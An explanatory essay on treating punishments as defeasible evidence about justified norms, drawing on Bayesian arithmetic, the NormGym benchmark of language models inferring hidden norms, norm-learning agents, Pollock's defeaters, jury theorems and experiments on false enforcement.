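# Treating Sanctions as Defeasible Evidence about Justified Norms

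## Sanctions, enforced norms and justified norms

People learn much of what they know about rules from punishment. A child hears a parent scold a sibling, a new employee notices the silence after someone takes the wrong chair, and software agents now learn from records of which actions drew a penalty. Any of these learners can take a penalty as proof that the act was wrong, or treat it as defeasible evidence about justified norms, the rules people have good reason to follow. Such evidence normally counts for something, but it may count for very little once the learner finds out more about who punished and why.

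Research on this topic is spread across several fields. Computer scientists build agents that infer rules from penalties, cognitive scientists study what people conclude about a punisher, economists study what enforcers gain, and moral and political philosophers ask when a rule is justifiable to the people it binds. These fields use some of the same words for different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

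### Four terms and an example

A *sanction* is a penalty or an expression of disapproval in response to what someone did. Social scientists often count rewards as sanctions too. The encyclopedia entry *Norms*, for example, includes both bonuses and fines, and both approval and disapproval. The narrower sense is enough for questions about punishment. The *enforcer* is whoever or whatever imposes the sanction, which may be an official, an institution, a neighbour or a piece of software.

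Sanctions affect people besides their targets. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) defines sanctions as utterances or actions that convey social approval or disapproval, and attributes much of their effect to what third parties learn. In its example, someone remarks to a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. The prime minister presumably never hears the remark, but the friend gets a firmer idea of how prime ministers should behave.

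An *enforced norm* is a rule whose breach regularly draws a sanction in some community. An observer could identify one by counting how often breaches draw sanctions, without having any opinion about the rule. Leibo and colleagues similarly call behaviour normative when a widespread, conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had earlier held that a norm exists wherever people regularly act in a certain way and are punished when they don't. Critics answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), that some social norms involve no sanctions at all, and that people often comply when nobody could catch them. Neither point counts against the narrower term "enforced norm", which doesn't cover norms that nobody enforces.

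Another of the critics' objections, that a sanction has to be recognisable as one, does carry over. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, defecting is both the offence and the only way to punish it, so an onlooker who sees a player defect cannot tell which it was. The same problem arises outside the laboratory. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) point out in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* that drivers honk both to scold and to warn, though they think the context usually makes the meaning clear.

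A *justified norm* is a rule that the people bound by it have good reason to follow, whether or not anyone enforces it. Fear of a fine is a good reason to comply, but it cannot justify the rule, because it would disappear if the fine were removed. A rule can be justified even if its content is arbitrary. Driving on the left is no better in itself than driving on the right, but once everyone else drives on the left, each driver has a strong reason to do the same, even without police.

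Philosophers draw a similar distinction between two senses of "morality". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, the descriptive sense refers to codes of conduct that a society, group or individual accepts, and the normative sense refers to a code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. The entry compares this to the difference between what people regard as food and what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed. Enforced norms belong with the descriptive sense and justified norms with the normative sense, although "justified norm" is broader than "moral rule" because it also includes traffic rules.

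In a hypothetical case, an inspector fines people who sell food without a licence. The stated reason is hygiene, but his office keeps the fines and licensed shops gain trade. The fine is the sanction, the inspector is the enforcer, and "do not sell food without a licence" is the enforced norm. These facts do not settle whether it is also a justified norm.

### Two inferences

A learner who sees a sanction can infer that a rule is enforced locally, and from that infer that the rule is justified.

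The learner makes the first inference by finding a pattern. This can fail if the learner mistakes a warning for a rebuke, treats a one-off penalty as part of a pattern, or focuses on the wrong feature of the act. More observation generally helps with all three errors.

More observation does not help in the same way with the second inference, because the learner may already know that the rule is enforced. The inference requires a link between a rule's being enforced and there being good reason to follow it, and social science gives no general guarantee of one. Some theorists explain norms by their useful functions, such as reducing social costs or preventing market failures. Critics reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms, that the mere presence of a norm does not show that it exists to serve a function, and that many norms are harmful or inefficient, including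 those that discriminate against women and minorities. A norm's long survival does not prove much either. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the example of corruption, which can persist even when it brings a society close to collapse.

Some thinkers would deny that there are two inferences to draw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on morality, the sociologist Émile Durkheim held that morality is simply a matter of how a society enforces whatever social rules it has. If that is right, once we have shown that a rule is enforced, there is nothing more to show about its moral status. The philosopher Abraham Edel complained in 1962 that anthropologists were in danger of merging the concepts of morality and social control. Separating enforced norms from justified norms is a way to avoid this.

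A milder position is now more common. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on morality contrasts Durkheimian and cultural-evolutionary views, on which what is moral is whatever people agree on, with realist views, on which a whole community can be mistaken. The agreement view still keeps the two inferences separate, because communities enforce some widely unpopular rules and agree on many things that nobody polices. So even someone who thinks agreement alone justifies a norm has to ask whether a given penalty reflects agreement or only the wishes of whoever had the power to punish. Only the stricter view, that enforcement itself makes a rule right, removes this question.

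### Bayes' rule in odds form

The two inferences can differ a great deal in strength, and some arithmetic makes the difference visible. Bayes' rule says how far an observation should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false; a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. In the form that appears in the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, it reads:

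posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior and posterior odds are the odds of the hypothesis before and after the observation. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the observation supports the hypothesis.

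Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar library sees a librarian rebuke a reader who has a drink on the desk. The visitor wonders whether the library enforces a ban on drinks and whether a ban would be justified. To illustrate with invented figures, imagine 200 libraries that look the same from the reading room. In 100 of them, the books are fragile and a ban would be justified. In the other 100, a spilled drink would do no harm. Of the first hundred, 30 enforce a ban, and of the second, 10 do. A visitor sees a rebuke like this one in 6 out of 10 libraries that enforce a ban, and in 1 out of 10 that don't, where the rebuke is for something else, such as talking.

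| | Libraries | Libraries where the visitor sees a rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Ban justified and enforced | 30 | 18 |
| Ban justified, not enforced | 70 | 7 |
| Ban not justified, but enforced | 10 | 6 |
| Ban neither justified nor enforced | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 200 | 40 |

Of the 200 libraries, 40 enforce a ban and 160 do not, so the prior odds of enforcement are 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.1, or 6, so the posterior odds are 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. This matches the table, in which the visitor sees a rebuke in 40 libraries and 24 of those enforce a ban.

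A ban would be justified in 100 of the libraries and unjustified in the other 100, so the prior odds of justification are even. The visitor sees a rebuke in 25 of the first group and 15 of the second. Seeing one therefore raises the probability that a ban is justified from 50% to 62.5%. The likelihood ratio is 25/15, or about 1.7, compared with six for enforcement.

Suppose the visitor then finds a notice on the wall and becomes certain that the ban is in force. The probability that it is justified rises to 30 in 40, or 75%. Further rebukes from the librarian cannot raise it any higher, because in this set-up they depend only on whether there is a ban. The 75% comes from the assumption that justified bans are three times as likely to be enforced as unjustified ones. If both kinds were equally likely to be enforced, a rebuke would be no evidence that the ban is justified, though it would be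 just as good evidence as before that the ban is in force.

### Sanctions as ground truth: NormGym

A learner treats a label as *ground truth* when it takes the label to be correct by definition. In Bayes' rule, this means that the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of a sanction given a permissible act, is zero. A single sanction then makes the learner certain that the act was impermissible, whatever it believed before, and nothing it later discovers about the enforcer can change that conclusion. A learner that treats sanctions as defeasible evidence assigns this probability a value above zero, so later information can still defeat the evidence.

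*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a very clean instance of learning from ground truth. It is a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, set on a grid laid out as one of ten public places, such as a café, a bank or a library. A newcomer joins a community of six to ten agents, itself included, and has an errand to run, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community has an unstated norm. Agents can physically break it, but a red cross then appears on the offender for one step, visible to everyone. The newcomer loses 20 points each time it breaks the norm itself and earns 10 for completing a goal.

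Li and colleagues define the public sanction for each agent's move as 1 − *w*, where *w* is 1 if the move is permissible under the hidden norm and 0 if it is not. Every impermissible move therefore draws a sanction, and no permissible move does. Collisions don't produce misleading sanctions, because a move that another agent forces by pushing never counts as a violation. The researchers also tell the language models that a red cross marks an action that violated the social norm. They don't express this as a likelihood ratio, but a sanction's likelihood ratio in favor of impermissibility is infinite because permissible moves are never sanctioned.

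An agent that gets a cross still doesn't know which rule produced it. If it gets one at the bottom door, it may have used the wrong door, moved on the wrong turn, or worn the wrong colour of shirt for that door. The 50 norms come in four families: 12 on access (everyone must leave by the left door), 11 on procedure (move only on even-numbered turns), 16 on coordination (queue in a zigzag of a particular shape) and 11 on allocation (fill the seats from left to right). All are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot pass by recalling familiar manners from its training data.

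The newcomer has 200 steps in the café to watch, act and write down its best guess at the norm. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are violations to see. The guess is then frozen, and the newcomer plays three new episodes in the café and three in a layout it has not seen. In all six, the shortest route to the goal breaks the norm. The main score, joint success, requires the newcomer to finish the errand without any violations.

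Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best among the language models, with 55.3% joint success in the café and 51.3% in new layouts. In the café, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%, while four smaller open models had almost no joint success. The errands themselves were easy, as Opus 5's task score of 95.7% shows. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success in the café rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of the difficulty was in working out the norm. The best human performance on each of 25 norms averaged 88%, which shows that the tasks are solvable but doesn't measure how well the average person does.

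The models made poor use of what happened to others. Their beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It then observed 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but dropped the rule only after one of its own moves received a cross. Fine-tuning a small model raised its joint success on unfamiliar norms from 0% to at most 13.7%, but its beliefs still barely changed in response to others' behaviour.

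Some of that gap may come from the set-up. In the prompts that Li and colleagues print, the text and the running memory describe the newcomer's own violations in words, whereas the crosses on other agents appear in the picture. The model that judged whether beliefs were correct, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models under test, although human raters agreed with about 70% of its verdicts. Still, if Leibo and colleagues are right that sanctions work largely by informing bystanders, the gap is a serious weakness. It concerns only the first inference, and NormGym does not score the second.

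### When the enforcer has something to gain

The definition in NormGym suits its purpose. The benchmark needs an answer key, and because the rules are arbitrary, the community's own classification is the only possible one. There is no independent fact about zigzag queues that the community could get wrong. There is also no enforcer whose motives could matter. Agents can only move in four directions or wait, so they cannot punish each other. The program draws the cross, and nobody collects the 20 points that the offender loses.

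NormGym's norms can look different outside the simulation. Several of the allocation norms assign doors or seats by social group, which the agents display as orange, green or blue shirts, and another allows only one group at a time into a marked zone. The colours have no meaning on the grid, and a compliant agent suffers nothing worse than a longer walk. In a real café, a newcomer who noticed that one group always had to leave by the side door would want to know who made the rule and who benefits from it. A learner with NormGym's definition built in would have nothing more to learn once it had worked out which door went with which group.

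Li and colleagues acknowledge that real settings may have noisy feedback, heterogeneous behaviour and norms that change. Self-interested enforcement is a different problem from noise. Random errors tend to cancel as observations accumulate, but an enforcer who profits from a certain kind of penalty errs in the same direction every time. A thousand such penalties may therefore be little better evidence than one about whether a norm is justified.

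In an older system, Vinitsky and colleagues gave each agent a classifier that predicts from another agent's appearance whether the group would punish it. The classifier trains on a public record of every occasion when one agent could have hit another with a "zapping" beam, labeled 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Each agent earns a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts group disapproval and is penalized for zapping when it does not. Whether an act is a transgression depends entirely on whether the group has punished similar acts before, with no hidden norm behind the labels.

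In one of Vinitsky and colleagues' two games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if the group settles on one. Groups with the classifier did so more often than groups without it, and collected more reward overall. But agents in this game also zap one another to get at the berries. These zaps are recorded with the same label as zaps for shirking, so the classifier cannot tell them apart. The researchers suggest that the first pattern it learns may simply be to zap anyone who might compete for a berry in view. Other researchers have since built learners that allow for improper sanctions, which this classifier does not.

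The agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' model could also settle on a colour that none of them preferred. Half preferred red berries and half green, but if a group happened to plant blue early on and punish those who did not join in, the classifiers learned that pattern, and some runs ended with mostly blue fields. Vinitsky and colleagues concede that in some games their design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They count this in its favour as a model of human societies, where such norms are common.

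## What defeasible evidence is, and why enforcement might count as evidence

A learner that takes its group's punishments as the standard, as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents do, will learn a harmful norm as readily as a good one. To do better, it has to treat each sanction as a reason that later information can defeat. Philosophers have a fairly settled account of such reasons, which goes back to 1948, when the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the word "defeasible" into the philosophy of law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits John Pollock, who built on work by Roderick Chisholm, with the theory that most later writers start from.

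### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, begins with the fact that most good reasoning does not guarantee its conclusion. If a wall looks grey, it is reasonable to believe that it is grey, although it may be white and badly lit. This reasoning is defeasible because new information can force someone to give up the conclusion while keeping every premise, including that the wall looked grey. In a deductive argument, anyone who gives up the conclusion must also give up a premise.

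His main example concerns swans. Someone who has seen many white swans and no others concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells her that some are not. His remark is a *rebutting defeater* because it supports the opposite conclusion. Next Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an *undercutting defeater* because it removes her reason to infer that some swans are not white from Herbert's saying so, without denying that he said it or supporting the claim that all swans are white. She is then justified again in concluding from the swans she has seen that all swans are white.

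The food inspector's fine on an unlicensed seller is, on the face of it, some reason to think the licence rule is justified. A learner could find evidence that rebuts this argument or evidence that undercuts it. If hospital records from the years before the rule, when anyone could sell food in the street, show no illness from street food, they rebut the argument. If the learner instead finds out that the town pays the inspector for each fine he writes, that undercuts it. His pay has no bearing on whether the food is clean, but it would have given him a motive to write the fine either way.

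Either defeater can itself be defeated. If people with food poisoning in that town usually stay at home, the hospital records are much weaker evidence than they seemed. If the learner's informant confused the inspector with a parking warden, the fine regains its weight as evidence.

Likelihood ratios express the same distinction in numbers. In an example with invented figures, the learner starts with a 50% probability that the licence rule is justified. If the inspector earns a fixed salary, the learner would see a fine in 60% of towns where such a rule is justified and in 20% of towns where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing a fine raises the probability to 75%.

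The hospital records are a separate observation with their own ratio. If clean records turn up in 10% of towns where the rule is justified and 60% of towns where it isn't, that ratio is 1/6. Multiplying it by the fine's ratio gives odds of 1/2, or a probability of one in three. This assumes that the fine and the records are independent once we know whether the rule is justified. The fine still counts for as much as it did before, and without it the records would have lowered the probability to one in seven.

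Paying inspectors for each fine works differently, because it changes the likelihood ratio of the fine itself. An inspector on commission might fine someone in 90% of towns where the rule is justified and in 80% of towns where it is not. The ratio then falls to 1.125, and the probability that the rule is justified falls to 53%. That is still above the learner's starting point of 50%, because learning about the commission gave no reason to think the rule was bad.

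Actual discoveries often combine the two. If towns that pay commission also tend to pass bad rules, learning that a town pays commission weakens the fine as evidence for the rule and also counts against the rule itself.

The simple account of defeaters above leaves out how strong each reason is, though Pollock dealt with strength in other work. If two equally reliable people come in from outside, and one says it is raining while the other says it isn't, Pollock holds that each argument defeats the other and that we should form no belief about the weather. Two equal and opposite likelihood ratios also cancel. Strength matters when the evidence is stronger on one side, and likelihood ratios are a convenient way to express it when weighing a hundred sanctions of uneven quality.

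### Discounting, excluding and reversing

Lowering the ratio from 3 to 1.125 is *discounting*. A learner could go further and *exclude* the fine, ignoring it entirely, as a court may refuse to hear evidence from an illegal search however convincing it is. Exclusion sets the ratio to exactly 1, which is close to 1.125 for a single fine. But if ten inspectors on commission each decide separately to fine people under the same rule, their discounted fines multiply to a ratio of about 3.2, while excluding all ten keeps the ratio at 1.

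Excluding sanctions from the evidence therefore discards information. This can still be sensible if working out how much to discount them would take more effort than the evidence is worth, or if somebody would flood the learner with sanctions as soon as it gave them any weight.

*Reversing* a sanction means giving it a ratio below 1, so that a fine counts against the rule. For example, the licensed shops might decide which rules the inspector enforces, and want him to enforce rules that keep out harmless competitors but ignore real hygiene rules, which would cost the shops money too. A fine would then be a sign that the rule protects the shops from competition.

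| What the learner knows about the inspector | Chance of a fine if the rule is justified | Chance of a fine if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the rule is justified, after a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary, nothing to gain | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Earns a commission on each fine | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| Takes orders from the licensed shops | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 29% |

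An observer needs much better information to reverse an enforcer's judgments than to discount them. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, point out that a voter who discovers that his judgments are worse than chance can become competent by reversing all of them. An observer can do the same with an enforcer's judgments, provided the enforcer is reliably wrong. Greed alone doesn't make an inspector reliably wrong, since one paid on commission will fine dirty and clean stalls alike. Learning that an inspector is corrupt therefore usually doesn't justify concluding that the rule is bad.

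### The argument from enforcement to justification

The figures so far depend on the assumption that a fine from a disinterested inspector has a ratio above 1, which needs an argument. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a paper on software agents that infer norms from one another's behaviour, treats sanctions both as evidence that a norm exists and as motivation to comply with it. But evidence that a norm exists is not by itself evidence that it is justified. The motivating role adds a further problem, because when people comply out of fear, their compliance adds little to the evidence the sanctions already provided.

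The case for going further can take the form of a four-step argument. It is a reconstruction, with parts from writers who mostly had other purposes:

1. Enforcers often respond to real harms or wrongs.
2. People tend to drop rules that serve no one.
3. Many enforcers judge independently of one another.
4. So enforcement is more probable when a rule is justified than when it is not.

The conclusion is a comparison, which the word "often" in the opening premise does not support by itself. As with the library's ban on drinks, enforcement does not indicate whether a rule is justified if justified and unjustified rules are equally likely to be enforced. The argument requires that enforcers leave harmless conduct alone more often than harmful conduct.

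### Harm, usefulness and survival

Laboratory evidence gives some support to the idea that enforcers respond to harm. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, review experiments with games in which each player can contribute to a common good or benefit from others' contributions without adding their own. Both players and onlookers punish those who don't contribute, even when punishing costs them money and they can expect no later gain. However, the same review mentions that players who cannot talk to one another sometimes punish too much.

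Outside the laboratory, there are clear cases of enforcement without any underlying harm. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) take up the sociologist Kai Erikson's observation that a witch hunt begins with an outbreak of enforcement but no outbreak of deviance. Anxious neighbours accuse others to secure their own standing, and the accused save themselves by naming more names, so accusations multiply even though there are no witches. Enforcement can even work against the common good. *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* presents a model in which incentives to work for the group lead its members to enforce norms that oppose the group's interest. In a familiar example, workers shun a colleague for producing too much.

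The claim about survival has a long history in conservative thought. Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that any one person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over centuries. Friedrich Hayek later proposed that good rules spread because groups whose rules happened to work grew faster than others or found imitators, even though nobody had designed the rules or understood why they worked.

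The anthropologist Joseph Henrich studied Fijian villages where custom forbids pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat certain sea creatures, including the species most likely to carry a dangerous toxin. When he asked about the rule, the women did not mention poison. Some said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin. A woman who followed only the customs she could give a good reason for would have dropped this one and run a greater risk of poisoning. Cases like this are a strong reason to give an enforced rule some credit before anyone can explain it.

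Critics have attacked the step from examples to a general presumption. Jon Elster objected that explanations of this type often name a benefit without showing how it keeps the practice going. Robert Edgerton's *Sick Societies* (1992) collects customs that lasted even though they harmed the people who kept them. Hayek's mechanism also favours rules that help a group grow or displace its neighbours, whether or not they are justified, and a rule that keeps half the population in servitude may do that very well. The mechanism is also slow. A rule that was useful when it spread can outlive its use because people go on punishing those who break it.

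The premise as stated also leaves open whom a surviving rule serves. Willer and colleagues sort theories of why norms exist into three schools. Functionalists hold that norms serve society at large, conflict theorists such as Marx and Engels that they serve dominant groups, and utilitarians that they serve the people who enforce them. All three can accept that rules serving no one die out. But if the conflict theorists are right about some rule, its survival shows only that it serves somebody powerful. The licence rule would easily meet that condition, since it serves the licensed shops and the inspector's office. Survival is better evidence that a rule is justified when the people it burdens are the ones who could abolish it.

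### Condorcet's theorem and independent judgment

One enforcer may be mistaken or self-interested, but perhaps many could not all be. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives this thought a mathematical basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' chances of being right are independent, then the majority in a larger odd-numbered group is more likely to be right, and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

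The probability that a majority is right grows quickly with the number of judges. If each judge is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. The probability rises to about 75% for eleven judges and about 98% for 101.

With sanctions, a person's "vote" is whether they condemn a type of act, and the correct vote depends on whether the rule against it is justified. Suppose people are right 60% of the time, whether or not the rule is justified. Each condemnation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each considered refusal to condemn has a ratio of 1/1.5. If ten people all condemn the act, the combined ratio is about 58. If six condemn it and four do not, the four refusals cancel four of the condemnations, and the ratio is 1.5², or 2.25. An observer who counts the six condemnations but overlooks the four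 people who watched and saw nothing wrong will be far too confident. Bystanders' silence is hard to interpret, though, because some keep quiet out of caution.

The figure of 58 assumes that the ten judged independently, which requires more than never having spoken to one another. As the encyclopedia entry explains, people who don't influence each other's judgments still tend to be right or wrong together if something has influenced them all. Enforcers usually have a great deal in common, such as a language, a religion or a newspaper. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors in a courtroom have access to the truth only through one shared body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them. Officials who apply a written rule are an extreme case. If a hundred inspectors fine people under the same by-law,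 their fines reflect at most one judgment, that of the council that passed it.

Opinion leaders also make majorities less reliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann report a result about groups in which each member follows a leader with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. If a member judging alone is right with probability *p*, the majority of a very large group is certain to be right only if the probability of following is below 1 − 1/(2*p*). For *p* = 0.6, that threshold is one in six. Suppose each member follows the leader with probability 0.3. When the leader is wrong, each member is right with probability 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so the majority of a large crowd will almost certainly be wrong as well. A crowd of ten thousand is then no more reliable than its leader, who is right 60% of the time.

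Dietrich and Spiekermann rescue part of the theorem. They let competence vary with the circumstances and assume only that it is high more often than it is correspondingly low. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below certainty. If a shared upbringing leads people to the right view of some kind of rule in four societies out of five and to the wrong view in the fifth, no crowd within one society, however large, can be more than 80% reliable.

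### Enforcing a rule that one privately rejects

People whose views come from shared influences still hold those views sincerely. Centola and colleagues asked whether a population could also come to enforce a norm that nearly everyone in it privately opposed. They proposed that people who comply only to fit in worry that others will realize this, and that punishing someone else is an easy way to look sincere.

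They tested the idea in a simulation of 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Fewer than 1% are true believers, who always comply and who punish deviance if more than one in eight of their neighbours deviates. The rest oppose the norm with a conviction between 0 and 0.38. An opponent complies when the share of neighbours enforcing the norm, minus the share enforcing the opposite, exceeds this conviction. If the difference exceeds it by more than 0.125, which represents the burden of enforcing, the opponent also starts to enforce the norm. At first, everyone acts on private belief and nobody punishes anyone.

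When every agent could observe all the others, five believers were too small a fraction to influence anyone. Five believers scattered at random also failed to spread the norm when agents could observe only their neighbours. But five believers placed side by side set off a cascade. An opponent next to three enforcing believers faces a pressure of 3/8, or 0.375, which is enough to turn the opponents with a conviction below 0.25, about two-thirds of them, into enforcers. These new enforcers then press on their own neighbours. Eventually nearly the whole population was complying and enforcing, and the believers could stop enforcing because they no longer saw any deviance to punish. Adding an equal number of opponents who never gave in did not prevent the cascade.

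Some of the variations weaken the inference from the amount of punishment to the amount of support for a rule. Under certain conditions, five believers could start a cascade when 500 could not, partly because believers become less willing to enforce a rule when they see many others complying. When the researchers added some randomness to the agents' decisions, cascades started without any believers. A simulation shows only that such things can happen, and Centola and colleagues accept the comparison of theirs to a fairy tale.

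Willer and colleagues then looked for the behaviour in people. In their first study, 52 students (one of whom was lost to a computer crash) each tasted three samples of non-alcoholic wine at a computer terminal. Two samples came from the same bottle, and the third contained vinegar. Before giving a rating, each student saw four others, all simulated, praise one of the identical samples and rate the other below the vinegar. A sixth taster, also simulated, later disagreed with those four and rated the identical samples alike. The students then graded one another's skill as tasters, half of them publicly and half anonymously.

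Of the 51 students, 27 rated the condemned sample below its twin. Among these 27, those who graded in public gave the dissenter worse grades than the majority, while those who graded in private preferred the dissenter. Students who had not gone along with the majority preferred the dissenter in both settings. Some of the 27 may not have been conforming, since tastes evidently varied: 11 students rated the condemned sample *above* its twin, which nobody had encouraged them to do. But students were randomly assigned to grade in public or in private, so the difference between public and private grades is harder to explain by taste.

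The second study replaced wine with a deliberately meaningless academic text attributed to a Harvard professor. Sixteen students who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.56, on a scale where an A counts as 4. Sixty who graded it publicly, after four simulated participants had praised it, gave it an average of 2.73. As in the wine study, those who had joined in the praise graded a lone critic lower than the admirers when others could see their grades, but graded them similarly when nobody could.

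How onlookers interpret such behaviour matters most to a learner. In the third study, 45 students read about a person who had praised the same text in a group discussion, and guessed what he had privately thought of it. On average, they put his private opinion at 7.73 out of 10 if they learned that he had also given a critic a low mark, and at 6.31 if he had marked the critic and a fellow admirer equally. The punishment therefore made him look more sincere, in a setting designed to make pretence plausible. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan argue in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that if this held generally, a norm would have enforcers for as long as a group had insecure members with something to prove.

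These findings have limits. In a pilot version, the simulated tasters praised the vinegar and the students refused to follow them, so people seem to need some doubt about the right answer before they conform, unless the pressure is severe. The students also lost nothing by punishing others, and a wine rating is not a moral rule. But the same gap between public and private views appears in more serious cases. Centola and colleagues cite research finding that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. They also cite a study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives, whose members overestimated support for dietary rules that they enforced in public and broke in private.

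False enforcement undercuts the argument from numbers without rebutting its conclusion, since a rule can be unpopular and justified, as many taxes are. But the learner can no longer count each sanction as a separate judgment in the rule's favour. Willer and colleagues suggest a useful check when they treat private enforcement as the real test of conviction, because a person who disapproves when nobody is watching probably means it. They also suppose that most norms have sincere enforcers, which would explain why onlookers believe the pretenders.

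The conclusion that enforcement favours justified rules therefore holds only in some settings. A ratio well above 1 is reasonable when enforcers live under the rule themselves and would object to a breach even in private. If one office writes the rule and keeps the fines, the argument gives no reason to set the ratio above 1, and the learner has to examine the enforcer's motives, for which formal models exist.

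### Hume's objection

Even if the case is favourable and all three premises hold, an objection from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) remains. Hume noticed that writers on morality describe what is the case and then begin to talk about what ought to be, without explaining how they got from one to the other. No number of facts about what happened, such as that an inspector fined a vendor, entails that vendors ought to have licences.

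A defender of the argument can grant all of this, because the fine was only ever supposed to be evidence. A doctor's prescription is evidence that a patient ought to take a drug. What makes it true that he ought to take it is his infection and the drug's effect on it, and he would have had the same reason if the doctor had forgotten to write anything down. In the same way, a fine may indicate that a rule is justified while contributing nothing to its justification. (Conventions such as driving on the left are a partial exception, since enforcement helps to keep up the general compliance that gives each driver a reason.)

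Hume's better-known worry is that past experience does not guarantee anything about the future. Pollock thinks Hume should have concluded from this that good reasoning need not be deductive. That only partly helps here, because a defeasible inference can still need a premise to connect the evidence to the conclusion. In the swan example, Herbert's remark counts as evidence because ornithologists are reliable about birds, which we can confirm by looking at birds. The matching premise for sanctions is that enforcers are reliable about which rules are justified. Nobody can check that without some independent view of which rules are justified.

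The missing premise is easier to see if we split the inference into two stages. The learner first infers from the fine that street food probably makes people ill. This is a factual inference, so Hume's point does not apply to it. To conclude that a rule is justified, the learner also needs a moral premise, such as that people have good reason to follow a rule that prevents serious harm to others and places only a modest burden on those who follow it, unless something else counts against it. No number of fines could supply that premise. A different moral premise would also change what the learner concludes from the same fine. A learner who cares only about harm will ask whether unlicensed food is dangerous, while one who also cares about fairness may think it matters that other vendors have paid for their licences.

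The Bayesian version also contains the moral premise, though less obviously. To claim that fines are three times as common in towns where the rule is justified, someone must already have decided in which towns it is justified. And if a person is certain that no rule is ever justified, their prior odds are zero and stay zero whatever the likelihood ratio.

The argument from enforcement requires that there be facts about which norms are justified. Some critics would deny that there are any, because they think questions about what a society should do have no correct answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss the 2016 referendum on whether the United Kingdom should remain in the European Union. They say that whether this question had a correct answer depends on how one reads "should" and on one's view of the nature of ethics. They also describe an intermediate position, on which there is a correct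 answer, but one specific to the group. Group-specific facts are enough for the argument, since a justified norm is one that the people bound by it have good reason to follow.

A learner who already has moral premises can still learn from sanctions, just as people can learn from an instrument that they had to calibrate by other means. Someone who is sure that rat-infested kitchens should close can check whether the inspector closes them and leaves the clean ones open. If he does, they can give his fines some weight in cases where the danger is harder to see. How much the check supports this depends on how closely those cases resemble the ones they checked. An inspector who is scrupulous about rats may be much less careful about licences if his office keeps the fines.

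## Allowing for mistaken and malicious sanctions

A learner has to decide how much to distrust an enforcer. The simplest method is to assume a fixed rate at which people, by mistake or out of malice, punish acts that break no norm. The library example used a rate of one in ten, the share of libraries with no ban on drinks where a visitor still saw a rebuke.

There are good reasons to set the rate above zero. A contribution to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) calls it naive to assume that a sanction signals a norm, because empirical studies trace many sanctions to errors, delayed reactions or blind revenge. Others are strategic retaliation against people who punish.

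### A fixed rate of improper punishment

Before 2016, software agents that learned norms mostly relied on one kind of evidence. Some looked for what triggered signs of disapproval, so they learned little where nearly everyone complied. Others looked for places that everyone avoided, which works only if hardly anyone breaks the rules. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced a calculation that uses both kinds of evidence and allows for false signals.

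The learner watches other agents travel through a network of points. A norm restricts their routes, for example by forbidding them to visit point *n* or to go directly from *c* to *n*. Sometimes the learner also sees a signal that somebody disapproved of a step. The learner cannot tell which norm the signal is about, or whether it is about a norm at all.

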